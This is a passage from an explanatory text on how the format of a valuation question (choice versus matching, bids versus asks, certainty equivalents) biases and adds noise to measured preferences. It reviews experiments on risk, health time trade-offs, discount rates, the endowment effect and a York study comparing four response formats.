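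Hershey and Schoemaker ran four experiments, covering gains and losses and both orders of the questions, and found serious inconsistencies in all four. The utility inferred for the sure sum was generally higher when people filled in a probability than when they filled in the sum. The size of the discrepancy depended strongly on whether the questions were about gains or losses and on the attitude to risk suggested by people's first answers.

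Their preferred explanation is a shift in the reference point, the position from which people count gains and losses. Suppose Sam says £22 for certain is as good as a 50% chance of £40. The gamble's average winnings are only £20, so he appears to enjoy risk. In the utility function used earlier, $u(x) = (x/40)^r$, his answer gives $r = 1.16$.

Sam then has to say what chance of £40 would be as good as a sure £22. The £22 is now a fixed part of the question, and he starts to think of it as his. Playing the gamble would mean gaining another £18 or losing the £22. If losses count double for him, the chance $p$ has to satisfy

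$$18p = 2 \times 22(1-p)$$

which gives $p = 71\%$. An analyst who takes this answer at face value gets $u(22) = 0.71$ and $r = 0.57$. Sam now appears almost as averse to risk as Ruth, although nothing about his tastes has changed except the point from which he counts.

Hershey and Schoemaker also show that random error can systematically bias the inferred utilities, because an error in the first answer carries over into the second question. For instance, some people who look risk-seeking at first have merely written too high a number by accident, and they will tend to look less risk-seeking the next time. But the bias that random error would produce did not match the one in the data. Hershey and Schoemaker also considered anchoring, strategic answers, regret, attachment to what one already has, and unequal attention to probabilities and prizes, but none of these on its own would produce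 the observed bias either.

More recent work gives noise a larger role. According to O'Donoghue and colleagues, Shubatt and Yang (2026) assume that people have stable preferences but represent values imprecisely in their minds, which researchers call noisy coding. Different valuation tasks use these imprecise values differently, so the answers can be biased in different ways. In their experiments, Shubatt and Yang found inconsistencies that fit this account.

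A simple version of the idea is the pull towards the middle from Shubatt and Yang's explanation of preference reversals. Suppose a risk-neutral person moves every answer one fifth of the way towards the middle, which is £20 for a sum between zero and £40, and 50% for a probability:

| Question | Accurate answer | Answer given | Apparent attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sure sum is as good as a 20% chance of £40? | £8 | £10.40 | Seeking |
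| What chance of £40 is as good as a sure £8? | 20% | 26% | Averse |
| What sure sum is as good as an 80% chance of £40? | £32 | £29.60 | Averse |
| What chance of £40 is as good as a sure £32? | 80% | 74% | Seeking |

In this example, filling in one blank makes the person look cautious and filling in the other makes them look risk-seeking, but which blank does which depends on the odds. The reference-point explanation predicts instead that filling in the probability makes people look more cautious whatever the odds. An experimenter could tell simple versions of the two explanations apart by varying the odds.

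Noisy coding also makes bias harder to distinguish from noise, because the same uncertainty can cause both the scatter in answers and their pull towards the middle. An easier question could reduce both. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that their tests assume symmetric noise and unbiased measurements, so those tests address a different possibility.

### Health: giving up years or gaining them

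Health economists in several countries use a matching question called the time trade-off to measure how bad an illness is. They might ask people how many years in full health are as good as ten years with back pain. If the answer is eight, and every year counts the same, a year with back pain is worth 8/10, or 0.8, of a healthy year.

The blank can also go on the other side, as in "How many years with back pain are as good as eight in full health?" *In search of a preferred preference elicitation method* (Attema and Brouwer, 2012) tested whether the position of the blank matters less in choices than in matching. Attema and Brouwer analysed the answers of 76 business students in Rotterdam, after dropping four who had preferred a plainly worse option. In the choice format, a computer offered a series of choices, each halving the range in which the student's point of indifference could lie.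 Each student answered in both formats, with the blank in both positions. As in Hershey and Schoemaker's experiments, an earlier answer supplied the fixed number in a later question, so a consistent student would arrive back at the starting number. Attema and Brouwer also used a separate task to measure how much students valued near years compared with distant ones, and took this into account when calculating the values.

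The mean values for a year with back pain were:

| Format | What the student adjusts | 3 years | 10 years | 31 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Healthy years | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Choice | Years with back pain | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Matching | Healthy years | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Matching | Years with back pain | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

(The column headings are approximate. In the versions that started from healthy years, the first numbers were 2, 7 and 26.)

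For the middle duration, the two matching versions give values of 0.80 and 0.62, while the two choice versions give nearly equal values. If every year counts the same, 0.80 means that just under nine years with back pain are worth seven healthy years, and 0.62 means that more than eleven are.

Loss aversion predicts the direction of the gap. A student who starts from ten years with back pain has to give up years to become healthy, and resists, which raises the value of the years with pain. A student who starts from seven healthy years has to give up good health, and demands many extra years in return, which lowers that value. Scale compatibility fits the results less well. Because the answers are always in years, scale compatibility should raise the value in both matching versions compared with choice, but the second version gave lower values than choice. Attema and Brouwer suspect that matching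 strengthens loss aversion by drawing attention to what the person has to give up.

They also calculated the average gap between each student's two values, ignoring its direction. For the middle duration, this was 0.20 in matching and 0.10 in choice. Comparing these figures with the average gap when direction counts helps to separate bias from noise. In matching, the average counting direction was 0.18, so nearly all of the inconsistency was in the same direction. In choice it was 0.01, so the students' inconsistencies almost cancelled out. The remaining inconsistency in choice may be noise or biases that differ from student to student. For the shortest duration, the average gap in matching was 0.33 ignoring direction and 0.32 counting it, while in choice it was 0.15 ignoring direction and 0.08 counting it. At 31 years, the size of the gap ignoring direction did not differ significantly between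 the two formats.

The choices contained some noise. Students gave the same answer 98% of the time when the computer repeated the second question in a series, but only 78% of the time when it repeated the third. By the third question, the options were usually closer in value, so the probit model would also predict more changes of mind.

Based on this evidence, Attema and Brouwer tentatively recommend choices, but they warn that consistent answers are not necessarily accurate. Their comparison would not reveal a bias that affects both choice versions equally, such as giving too much weight to length of life.

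### Discount rates and the sums on offer

A series of choices can also introduce a bias of its own, because the experimenter has to decide which options to offer. Hardisty and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure time preferences*, show this for discount rates, which describe how much less people value money they will receive later. They use the hyperbolic formula

$$V = \frac{A}{1+kD}$$

where $V$ is the present value of an amount $A$ that arrives after $D$ years, and a higher $k$ means more impatience. Someone who finds \$300 now as good as \$450 in a year has a $k$ of 0.5.

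In the matching condition, people filled in the future sum that would be as good as \$300 now. Others worked through a fixed list of choices between \$300 now and various later sums, or answered adaptive choices, where each answer determined the next offer. The analysis of the first study covers 316 people who passed an attention check, and includes only the format that each person saw first. The second study covers 276 people, each of whom saw only one format. The median values of $k$ for gains were:

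| Study | Largest sum in the fixed list | Matching | Fixed list | Adaptive choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$85,000 | 0.75 | 1.59 | 2.55 |
| 2 | \$10,000 | 1.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

In the first study, people seemed more impatient when they chose than when they matched. By the medians, \$300 now was as good as \$525 in a year for the matching group and \$777 in a year for the group with the fixed list. Contingent weighting would predict this if delay is the more prominent attribute. In the second study, people seemed more impatient when they matched, although the formats were much the same.

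Hardisty and colleagues attribute the turnaround to the sums on offer. Being asked to choose between \$300 today and \$85,000 next year may lead people to think that a reasonable person could hesitate. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the matching median also more than doubled, and the people who did the matching task had seen no such offers. The studies also used different groups of people, scenarios and delays, any of which could have contributed.

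Better evidence comes from within the first study, where some people did the matching task after a choice task. They gave more impatient matches than those who matched first, so the offers they had seen appear to have still influenced them. For losses, the order of the sums in the fixed list also made a significant difference.

It is harder to say which format was noisier. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers, was smallest for matching in the first study and largest for matching in the second. But this range reflects more than noise, because answers spread out when the typical answer is higher and people differ in how patient they really are. The hyperbolic formula fitted the matches best in both studies. In the second, its average $r^2$ for gains was 0.98 for matching, 0.92 for the fixed list and 0.88 for adaptive choices. People's matches therefore followed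 a smooth curve across delays, but a person who applies a simple rule to each blank could also produce one.

Hardisty and colleagues also checked the answers against behaviour. In the second study they correlated the discount rates with 19 outcomes, including smoking, savings, credit-card debt, and a choice between a \$100 gift certificate now and a \$200 one in a year (one participant received the certificate they chose). The correlations were low, but choices predicted the outcomes better overall, averaging about 0.18 against 0.10 for matching. The formats predicted the gift-certificate choice about equally well, although in the first study the fixed list had predicted a similar choice between cash payments far better than matching had.

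These correlations depend only on how people rank relative to one another. A format that doubled everyone's $k$ would predict smoking just as well as one that measured $k$ accurately. The advantage of choices may therefore come from lower noise, or from people weighing money and delay in much the same way when they choose in a survey and in daily life. The correlations do not show, in either case, whether the typical discount rate is nearer to 0.8 or to 1.7.

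## Buying and selling prices for the same thing

Asks are usually higher than bids for the same thing, as they were for Lichtenstein and Slovic's dollar bets. Neither the prominence effect nor scale compatibility explains the gap, because both prices are sums of money. Economists call it the endowment effect, a name that implies an explanation, that people value a thing more once they own it.

### Sellers, buyers and choosers

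The best-known evidence comes from the coffee mug experiments in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990). In the first, every second student in a group of 44 at Cornell University received a mug that sold for \$6 at the university bookstore. For each price on a list, the owners marked whether they would sell and the others marked whether they would buy. Because the mugs were assigned by seat, the two groups should have valued them about equally, and about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. Only a fifth of the expected trades took place, and the median ask was more than twice the median bid. The gap persisted over four rounds of trading, any of which could have been the one that counted. Two further experiments, in which people wrote down a price instead of marking a list, had similar results.

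Two later experiments added a third group, the choosers. At each price, a chooser picked either a mug or that sum in cash. The median values were:

| Experiment | People | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers | Trades expected | Trades made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 77 | \$7.12 | \$3.12 | \$2.87 | 12.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 117 | \$7.00 | \$3.50 | \$2.00 | 19 | 1 |

Choosers face the same options as sellers. At a price of \$5, both go home with either the mug or \$5, and the only difference is that the seller already has the mug. A buyer goes home with either a mug and \$5 less or what they came with. A gap between sellers and buyers could therefore arise because being given a mug makes sellers slightly richer, but this can't explain a gap between sellers and choosers.

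The difference between sellers and choosers accounts for most of the gap, \$4.00 of the \$4.25 in Experiment 6 and \$3.50 of the \$5.00 in Experiment 7. People seem to have been much more reluctant to give up a mug than to pay for one.

This complicates treating choices as the unbiased format. The sellers and the choosers both marked a list of choices between a mug and money, yet an analyst would infer a value of about \$7 from the sellers' choices and just over \$3 from the choosers'. Ownership also affects choices that involve no money. Knetsch found in 1989 that people given either a mug or a chocolate bar tended to keep it when they could swap it for the other.

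### Loss aversion, haggling, confusion and doubt

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler put the gap down to loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than an equal gain. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, set out the usual model. Let $g$ be what gaining the mug is worth in dollars and let $\lambda$ be the number by which people multiply losses. If the value of money is proportional to the amount, a seller, who loses a mug and gains cash, breaks even when the ask equals $\lambda g$. A buyer loses cash and gains a mug, and breaks even when $\lambda$ times the bid equals $g$. A chooser loses nothing. So

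$$\text{ask} = \lambda g, \qquad \text{chooser's value} = g, \qquad \text{bid} = g/\lambda$$

With $\lambda = 2$ and $g = 3.50$, the model predicts prices of \$7.00 for sellers, \$3.50 for choosers and \$1.75 for buyers, close to the medians in Experiment 7. It fits Experiment 6 less well. The sellers' and choosers' prices there imply a $\lambda$ of 2.28, so the model predicts that buyers would bid about \$1.37, less than half of what they did bid. The model can fit both experiments if mugs and money have separate multipliers, but then it explains less, because an extra multiplier can be adjusted to fit almost any pattern.

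A more mundane explanation for the gap is that people haggle out of habit. Those who usually gain by asking high and bidding low may keep doing so even when the rules make it pointless. To test this, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler first ran markets for tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a stated sum. Someone who haggles out of habit should haggle over a token too. But in the first four experiments, the token markets produced 91% of the expected trades, while the markets for mugs, pens and folding binoculars produced 31%. In a fifth experiment, the experimenters drew the price at random, so nobody could influence it. The median ask for a mug was still \$5.75 and the median bid \$2.25.

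The token markets are also evidence against simple confusion about the instructions, but they don't rule it out. A person with a \$4 token can read its value off the form, while a person with a mug has to come up with a value and understand why stating it honestly is best. Someone unsure why honesty is best may fall back on buying low and selling high.

In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) suspected that misconceptions of this sort explained the gaps in the literature. They pointed out that experimenters tried to prevent misconceptions but did not agree on what these were or how to avoid them. When Plott and Zeiler used procedures designed to neutralise them, the gap for mugs disappeared, which should not have happened if ownership by itself made people value a mug more. In their 2011 reply to critics, they say that such procedures can turn the gap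 for commodities "on and off".

Plott and Zeiler had also collected bids and asks for lotteries during the training rounds, but did not report them because they doubted the data's reliability. In a comment on the study, Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that the gap for those lotteries was significant and persistent. Prices from training rounds could still contain the mistakes that the training was meant to correct, but Isoni and colleagues also collected new data and, under the same procedures, again found a gap for lotteries but none for mugs.

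A misunderstanding of the pricing rule can't fully explain the gap, because it should affect mugs and lotteries alike. Simple attachment to whatever one owns can't fully explain it either, because the mugs would then have shown a gap too. The result for mugs is also less secure than it looked in 2011, because Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, failed to replicate Plott and Zeiler's findings.

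The gap may also arise because people are unsure how much they value the thing. Suppose Sam thinks a mug is worth somewhere between \$3 and \$7 to him. If he is cautious, he won't pay more than \$3 for it, in case it is worth no more than that, and he won't sell it for less than \$7, in case it is worth that much. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva developed this idea into a theory called Cautious Utility. It explains why tokens produce almost no gap, since nobody doubts what a token is worth. It could also explain why lotteries produce a gap even after careful training. It is less clear why training in the pricing rule would remove the gap for mugs, because learning the rule doesn't help Sam work out how much he wants a mug.

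### The size of the gap

The ratio of asks to bids varies widely with the item and the setting. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler discuss a study of park trees by Brookshire and Coursey, in which the ratio of mean asks to mean bids fell from 77 in a hypothetical survey to 5.6 in the last of a series of laboratory auctions. For lotteries, Chapman and colleagues calculate the ratios from their own surveys and from Isoni and colleagues' data.

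| Thing priced | Setting | Ask divided by bid |
|---|---|---|
| Park trees | Hypothetical survey | 77 (mean prices) |
| Park trees | Final laboratory auction | 5.6 (mean prices) |
| Chocolate bars | Stated prices, classroom | 2.8 (median prices) |
| Mugs | Random price, classroom | 2.6 (median prices) |
| Five lotteries | Isoni and colleagues' laboratory | 1 to 1.33 (median person) |
| Lottery tickets | Chapman and colleagues' surveys | 1.18 (median person) |

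Part of the variation comes from how the ratio is calculated. Chapman and colleagues' participants asked 90% of a ticket's expected value on average and bid 68%, a ratio of 1.32. Dividing each person's ask by their own bid instead gives a median ratio of 1.18 and a mean of 2.07. The mean is so much higher because a few people with tiny bids have huge ratios. A single multiplier for turning asks into bids would therefore need many qualifications, even for one kind of lottery ticket in one set of surveys.

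### The same people buying and selling

In most experiments on the gap between buying and selling prices, each participant either buys or sells. Researchers can then compare average prices, but can't tell whether someone who asks a high price would also offer one. Chapman and colleagues had each participant do both. They surveyed 4,000 American adults in three samples chosen to be representative, and surveyed 1,465 of them again about six months later. One ticket paid 10,000 points, worth about \$10, with a 50% chance, and otherwise nothing. When selling, participants owned the ticket. When buying, they received 10,000 points and could spend some of them on it. Both tasks used lists of choices with the same range of prices, and one task came near the beginning of the survey and the other near the end.

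Across the surveys, 58% of people asked more than they bid, 12% named the same price and 30% bid more than they asked. The last group is not necessarily confused, because buyers here receive a stake equal to the top prize, and expected utility theory then allows a cautious person like Ruth to bid more than she asks. The more common pattern of asking more than bidding therefore contradicts what the theory predicts for her.

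More surprisingly, the correlation between a person's bid and their ask for the same ticket was −0.08. People who asked for more did not tend to bid more, and if anything they bid slightly less.

Noise could have hidden a real relationship between bids and asks, so Chapman and colleagues used a second ticket to correct for it. Asks for the two tickets had a correlation of about 0.7, and so did bids. With that much noise, bids and asks would still have a measured correlation of about 0.7 if they were perfectly correlated apart from independent noise. Dividing the measured correlation of −0.08 by 0.7 gives −0.11, the same result as their more elaborate correction. Answers were also fairly stable over time, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.44 between two surveys six months apart for the measures that appeared in both. People's bids were therefore more closely related to their bids six months later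 than to their asks in the same survey.

Asks also agreed with certainty equivalents, while bids agreed with questions that fix the sure sum and ask how large a gamble's prize would have to be to match it. Someone whose asks suggest a dislike of risk may show no such dislike in bids. This pattern fits Hershey and Schoemaker's suggestion that people treat the fixed part of a question as something they already have. If so, a certainty equivalent resembles an ask even when nobody mentions selling, because the gamble is the fixed part.

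The survey results are also hard to reconcile with loss aversion as an explanation of the gap. In the usual models, people who are more averse to losses should have wider gaps. Chapman and colleagues measured aversion to losses in gambles in three ways. Two of the measures had essentially no relationship to the gap, and the third had a negative one. But Dean and Ortoleva found a positive relationship among students at Brown University, as did Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann with a physical object and a non-student sample in Germany. People may also weigh the loss of a mug differently from the loss of money, so a result for lottery tickets doesn't settle whether loss aversion explains the gap for mugs.

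The correlation between buying and selling prices was higher in some samples. After correction for noise, it was 0.16 among students at the University of Pittsburgh and 0.32 among the 156 people who scored in about the top 5% on a short intelligence test. Without the correction, it averaged 0.13 across five earlier laboratory studies with 790 people in total. These correlations are still low for two answers that are supposed to measure the same thing.

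### Why a constant gap would do less harm

An analyst could tolerate a gap between asks and bids that was the same for everybody. Suppose that Ruth, Sam and a third person, Nadia, bid \$3, \$4 and \$5 for a lottery ticket. The analyst sees only their asks and knows from other research that asks are \$4 higher than bids on average. The table shows two sets of asks that fit this average.

| Person | Actual bid | Ask, constant gap | Ask minus \$4 | Ask, no correlation | Ask minus \$4 |
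|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | \$3 | \$7 | \$3 | \$9 | \$5 |
| Sam | \$4 | \$8 | \$4 | \$6 | \$2 |
| Nadia | \$5 | \$9 | \$5 | \$9 | \$5 |

If the gap is constant, subtracting \$4 from each ask recovers every bid. The analyst may still not know whether the bids or the asks are closer to the underlying values, but both give the same order of the three people and the same differences between them. If bids and asks are uncorrelated, subtracting \$4 still gives the correct average bid, but the estimates for two of the three people are wrong. Sam drops from second place to last, and Ruth appears to value the ticket as much as Nadia does.

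With a correlation of −0.11, the best linear prediction of bids from asks explains only about 1% of the variation in bids (the correlation squared). An analyst who knows someone's ask can therefore predict their bid little better than by guessing the average bid for everyone. A government with a good estimate of the average gap between asks and bids might still use a survey of asks to estimate the average bid for a project, but the survey would help little in finding out who would pay the most.

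More questions wouldn't solve the problem, because the low correlation remains after the correction for noise. What differs from person to person is bias. If $v$ is a person's underlying value, $a$ the bias in their ask and $b$ the bias in their bid, then, leaving noise aside,

$$\text{cov}(\text{ask}, \text{bid}) = \text{var}(v) + \text{cov}(v,a) + \text{cov}(v,b) + \text{cov}(a,b)$$

where var measures how much a quantity differs between people and cov measures how far two quantities move together. The first term is positive whenever people value the ticket differently. A total near zero means either that their values hardly differ or that the other terms cancel the first. Loss aversion could do the cancelling, since it raises a person's ask and lowers their bid, which makes the last term negative. But Chapman and colleagues point out that the balance would have to be exact, and the people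 who were averse to losses in gambles were not the ones with the wide gaps. On Slovic's view that questions create preferences, there may be no single $v$ to begin with.

### A price that depends on the previous question

Even a single buying price can depend on the question asked before it. Surveys about public goods or health often open with a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone would pay €50, because people find this easier than naming a sum. The amount in the question may then act as an anchor, pulling later estimates towards it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec demonstrated this with ordinary products by first asking people whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asking for the most they would pay.

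Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, looked for the same effect in people's valuations of their own health, where one might expect preferences to be firmer. They surveyed 1,494 people in Spain and kept 1,184 after quality checks. Each person compared their present life with one of perfect health but lower consumption. The first question used a cut in consumption of 12.5%, 25% or 50%, chosen at random, and the second used a larger or smaller cut depending on the answer. Each person then stated the lowest consumption they would accept in exchange for perfect health, which implies a willingness to pay for it.

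Burone and Leitner estimate that 29% to 43% of any increase in the first amount carried over to the stated price. For someone who spends €1,000 a month, the highest first amount is €375 above the lowest. If a third of that difference carries over, seeing the highest amount instead of the lowest would raise the person's stated willingness to pay by about €125. This is evidence of bias, because the first amount was assigned at random.

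The effect of the second amount is harder to assess because the amount depends on the person's first answer, and therefore on what they were already willing to pay. After allowing for this, Burone and Leitner found no significant effect. In their survey, almost a third of people at first named a price outside the range implied by their two answers, and were then given a chance to explain or correct it.

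Most groups reacted similarly to the starting point, although highly educated people and those who said they could imagine the scenario were less affected by high first amounts. An analyst who knows the starting point can therefore estimate what people would have said after a different one. Burone and Leitner did so and used the results to rank people by well-being, measured as consumption minus willingness to pay for perfect health. Few of the rankings changed overall, but the changes were notable among people with similar levels of consumption. The correction doesn't show what people would have answered without a starting point, and Burone and Leitner question whether a true willingness to pay exists independently of how one asks.

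## Four response formats put to the same 24 people

The experiments so far mostly measured a gap between two formats, and few could estimate how noisy each format was. Hey and colleagues estimated both bias and noise for four formats: binary choices, bids, asks and certainty equivalents. The same people answered in all four, so differences between groups can't explain differences between formats. They concluded that choice was generally the best format. They also printed their estimates for each person, so readers can check how much that conclusion depends on their assumptions.

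### Five sessions in York

The 24 participants came to a laboratory at the University of York on five days. They worked with 28 pairs of gambles, whose prizes were £0, £10, £30 and £40 in varying combinations. Each person made all 28 choices on three occasions and gave one bid, one ask and one certainty equivalent for each of the 56 gambles, for a total of 84 choices and 168 prices. Participants earned £34.17 on average.

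In a revised version from November 2007, Hey and colleagues correct the rule for asks, so that the person with the lowest ask sells the gamble. They also say that every bidder received the stake. Paying it only to the winner would have given people a reason to bid far too much.

Researchers can also estimate each format's noise from separate groups of people. In *Alternative non-market value-elicitation methods*, seven independent samples valued the same good, one through an actual purchase and six through hypothetical questions. A single utility model covered all seven and allowed a different amount of noise for each format. But if each person answers in only one format, a person's own errors are harder to distinguish from differences between people. The York experiment has far fewer people but many more answers from each.

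### One utility function for all the answers

Hey and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person, using the utility function from the earlier examples, $u(x) = (x/40)^r$. Any value of $r$ implies a true certainty equivalent $V$ for each gamble. If the person states a price $v$, the model corrects it for bias and attributes the remaining discrepancy to noise:

$$a + bv = V + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, s^2)$$

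As before, the error is normal with standard deviation $s$, and choices follow the probit model. Each format has its own $s$, and each of the three pricing formats has its own $a$ and $b$, but $r$ is the same throughout. The program searches for the values that make all 252 answers most probable.

Two people answered every question exactly as expected value dictates. They had no noise or bias in any format, and Hey and colleagues left them out. Among the other 22, the median $r$ was 0.70, so the typical person was somewhat averse to risk. The averages were:

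| Format | Noise $s$ | Bias at £0 | Bias at £40 | Mean squared error at £0 | Mean squared error at £40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | £3.59 | 0 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Certainty equivalent | £3.78 | −£0.32 | −£1.37 | 14.4 | 16.2 |
| Ask | £4.04 | £3.03 | −£1.20 | 25.5 | 17.8 |
| Bid | £4.41 | £7.97 | £3.74 | 82.9 | 33.5 |

The bias columns show how much the model adds to a stated price of £0 or £40 to reach the true value, so a positive figure means the price was too low. The amount added is $a$ at £0 and $a + 40(b-1)$ at £40. Neither figure should be taken literally. For example, the model on average converts a bid of £40 into a value of £43.74, which is impossible for a gamble that never pays more than £40.

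In the middle of the range, at a stated price of £20, bids were on average £5.85 too low, asks £0.92 too low and certainty equivalents £0.85 too high. At that price, the model corrects the bids of 18 of the 22 people upwards. Asks were higher than bids, as they usually are, but they were not too high by the model's standard, and most of the distortion was in the bids.

Choice had the smallest mean squared error and bids had the largest. In its conclusion, the first version lists bids as the least noisy format, which contradicts its table. The November version corrects this to the noisiest. It also adds Wilcoxon tests, which rank the within-person differences and so limit the influence of extreme values. Choice was significantly less noisy than bids at the 5% level, but less noisy than asks and certainty equivalents only at the 10% level. The three pricing formats did not differ significantly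 in noise.

### One choice against two prices

The noise figures for choice and certainty equivalents measure different things, so the small advantage for choice in the noise column may understate the real one. For a choice, $s$ is the noise in comparing two gambles, whereas for a price it is the noise in valuing one. Ranking two gambles by price takes two prices, each with its own error.

If the errors are independent, their variances add up. The difference between two prices then has a variance of $s^2 + s^2$ and a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41 times that of a single price. The chance that the prices put the two gambles in the right order is

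$$\Phi\left(\frac{V_A - V_B}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The first person in the results had noise of £1.435 for choices and £2.691 for certainty equivalents. If gamble A is truly worth £1 more to this person than gamble B, the probability of picking A in a direct choice is $\Phi(1/1.435)$, or 0.76. The difference between two certainty equivalents has a standard deviation of £3.81, so the probability of pricing A higher is $\Phi(1/3.81)$, or 0.60.

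Hey and colleagues report 0.59. They appear to have divided the £1 difference by this person's $b$ of 1.171 as well, which would be right if the noise had been measured in stated prices. But their program measures the noise after correcting for bias, so multiplying both prices by the same number changes the difference and its noise in the same proportion, and $b$ cancels out.

This hardly matters for the first person, but it matters a great deal for Subject 17, whose $b$ for asks was only 0.123. Two of this person's asks £20 apart would correspond to true values just £2.46 apart. The published table gives Subject 17's asks an 82% chance of revealing a true difference of £1. Leaving out $b$ reduces that to 55%, about the same as for this person's choices.

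According to the published probabilities, choice is the best of the four formats for 14 of the 22 people when the true difference is £1. Recalculating the probabilities without $b$ gives the same 14. At that difference, the median published probability of a correct answer is 0.72 for choice and about 0.6 for each kind of price. At £3, it is 0.96 for choice and between 0.72 and 0.78 for prices.

The calculation assumes that the errors in the two prices are unrelated. If someone feels cautious for a whole session and prices everything £3 too low, that error cancels when the two prices are compared. A constant bias also cancels, so bids that are several pounds too low can still rank gambles correctly.

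### What the averages hide

The average noise of £3.59 for choice excludes subject 10, whose estimate was £95,958. Including it would raise the average to about £4,365. Hey and colleagues don't mention the exclusion in the first version, but they say in a footnote to the November version that they removed a clear outlier. The other averages still include subject 10's prices.

Of the remaining 21 people, three had estimates of £10.60, £14.86 and £18.19, which together make up more than half of the total. Without them, the average would be £1.76. Medians are less sensitive to such values, and they give choice a much larger lead:

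| Format | Average noise | Median noise | Median noise when comparing two gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | £3.59 | £1.64 | £1.64 |
| Certainty equivalent | £3.78 | £3.36 | £4.74 |
| Ask | £4.04 | £3.74 | £5.29 |
| Bid | £4.41 | £4.88 | £6.90 |

Putting Subject 10 back raises the median for choice to only £1.70. So for a typical person in this experiment, a choice was about three times as precise as a comparison of two certainty equivalents, though for a minority it was much less precise than any of the prices.

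The people in this minority were not necessarily careless. An estimate of £95,958 means that the model gives both options in every pair an equal chance of being chosen. This would fit someone who picked at random, but also someone whose choices consistently went against their prices. Subject 10's $r$ of 1.56 implies a taste for risk. If Subject 10 priced the riskier gambles highly but tended to choose the safer ones, as many people do in preference reversal experiments, the model would have to treat the conflict as noise, because it allows no bias in choices. The three rounds of choices could settle this, since a random chooser would change their answers between rounds more often than someone with a consistent habit, but the working paper doesn't report how often people repeated their choices.

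Subject 22 had an $r$ of 1.01 and noise of only £0.34 in certainty equivalents, but noise of £18.19 in choices. The gambles may be part of the reason. The order in which the appendix lists them suggests that the first (a sure £30) was paired with the 29th (an 80% chance of £40), the second with the 30th, and so on. If so, the expected values in each pair differ by at most £2. Someone who is nearly risk-neutral would then find every pair a close call and might choose by some other rule. Their choices can look like noise in the model even though they would reliably pick the better of two gambles whose expected values were £10 apart.

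The noise estimated from prices also includes more than random error. People priced each gamble only once in each format, so there are no repeated prices to compare, and the model counts any distance between the corrected price and the fitted value as noise. Someone who always rounds to the nearest £5 adds errors with a standard deviation of about £1.44, although they would give the same prices if asked again. A utility function that fits badly would also make prices look noisier than they are.

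Averaging also causes a problem in the mean squared errors, because Hey and colleagues squared the average noise and the average bias, which lets biases in opposite directions cancel out. At £0, the certainty equivalents have an average bias of only −£0.32, but this combines 13 people whose prices were too high with nine whose prices were too low. Ignoring direction, the average bias is £4.30. Averaging each person's squared error instead raises the mean squared error at £0 from 14.4 to about 51 for certainty equivalents and from 12.9 to about 35 for choice. The increase for choice comes mostly from the three people with very noisy choices. Choice still has the lower error, but both formats look much less accurate than in the published table.

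### Is choice really unbiased?

The November version offers some support for the assumption that choices are unbiased. In it, Hey and colleagues report that they also estimated a bias for choices, and that it did not differ significantly from zero for any individual. They offer the details only on request, so it isn't clear what kind of bias they tested for.

A habit of favouring the safer gamble would be hard to detect, because it would show up as a lower fitted $r$. If everybody's choices exaggerated their dislike of risk, the fitted $r$ would probably be too low, and so would the certainty equivalents it implies. Accurately stated certainty equivalents would then look too high, and bids that are too low would look more accurate than they are. The bias figures therefore measure how far prices depart from choices, given the assumed utility function.

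Comparisons between pricing formats depend less on this assumption, because if the fitted values shifted, the corrections for bids and asks would both tend to shift with them. A bid and an ask of the same amount imply true values about £4.90 apart on average, whether the amount is £0 or £40.

Hey and colleagues also tested whether the different formats imply the same utility function, and could not reject the hypothesis that they do. This is only weak support for using a single $r$ for each person, because the program gives each pricing format its own $a$ and $b$, which can absorb much of the disagreement before the test begins.

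### Noise that looks like bias

Some of the estimated bias may be noise. The program printed with the working paper sets $a$ and $b$ to bring the corrected prices as close as possible to the fitted values, which in effect predicts true values from stated prices. The best prediction from a noisy measurement is less extreme than the measurement, because an unusually high price is probably high partly by chance. This effect is called regression towards the mean.

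For example, suppose that the gambles' true values average £20 with a standard deviation of £9, which is close to the spread of expected values in the experiment. Suppose too that a person's asks are unbiased, with noise of £4. The best-fitting slope is then

$$b = \frac{9^2}{9^2 + 4^2} = 0.84$$

and $a$ is £3.30. The model would conclude that an ask of £0 is £3.30 too low and an ask of £40 is £3.30 too high, although there is no bias at all. The actual estimates for asks, £3.03 too low at one end and £1.20 too high at the other, have a similar pattern. A full likelihood for the stated prices would contain an extra term, the logarithm of $b$, which counteracts this flattening. The printed program leaves it out.

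Regression towards the mean has little effect in the middle of the range, where the line meets the average, so it can't explain why bids of about £20 were nearly £6 too low. The underbidding is the best-supported bias in the first table.

### How much each answer tells

Whether a price contains more information than a choice depends on the noise and on what the analyst wants to know. The original reason for asking for prices was the assumption that it does.

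For most people in the experiment, choice has a clear advantage for finding out which of two gambles they prefer. Averaging several certainty equivalents for each gamble would reduce the noise in the comparison, but the first person would have to give about seven per gamble, or fourteen in total, to match a single choice. This assumes that the errors in repeated certainty equivalents are independent.

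Prices have one advantage when there are many gambles. Pricing each of the 56 gambles ranks them all, which gives an answer, though a noisy one, for each of the 1,540 possible pairs. The 28 choices compare only 28 pairs directly, so the analyst has to infer the rest from the fitted utility function.

If the analyst wants to know what a gamble is worth in pounds, a useful measure is precision, which is one divided by the squared standard error. An unbiased price adds $1/s^2$ to the precision of an estimate. A choice between the gamble and a sure sum adds at most

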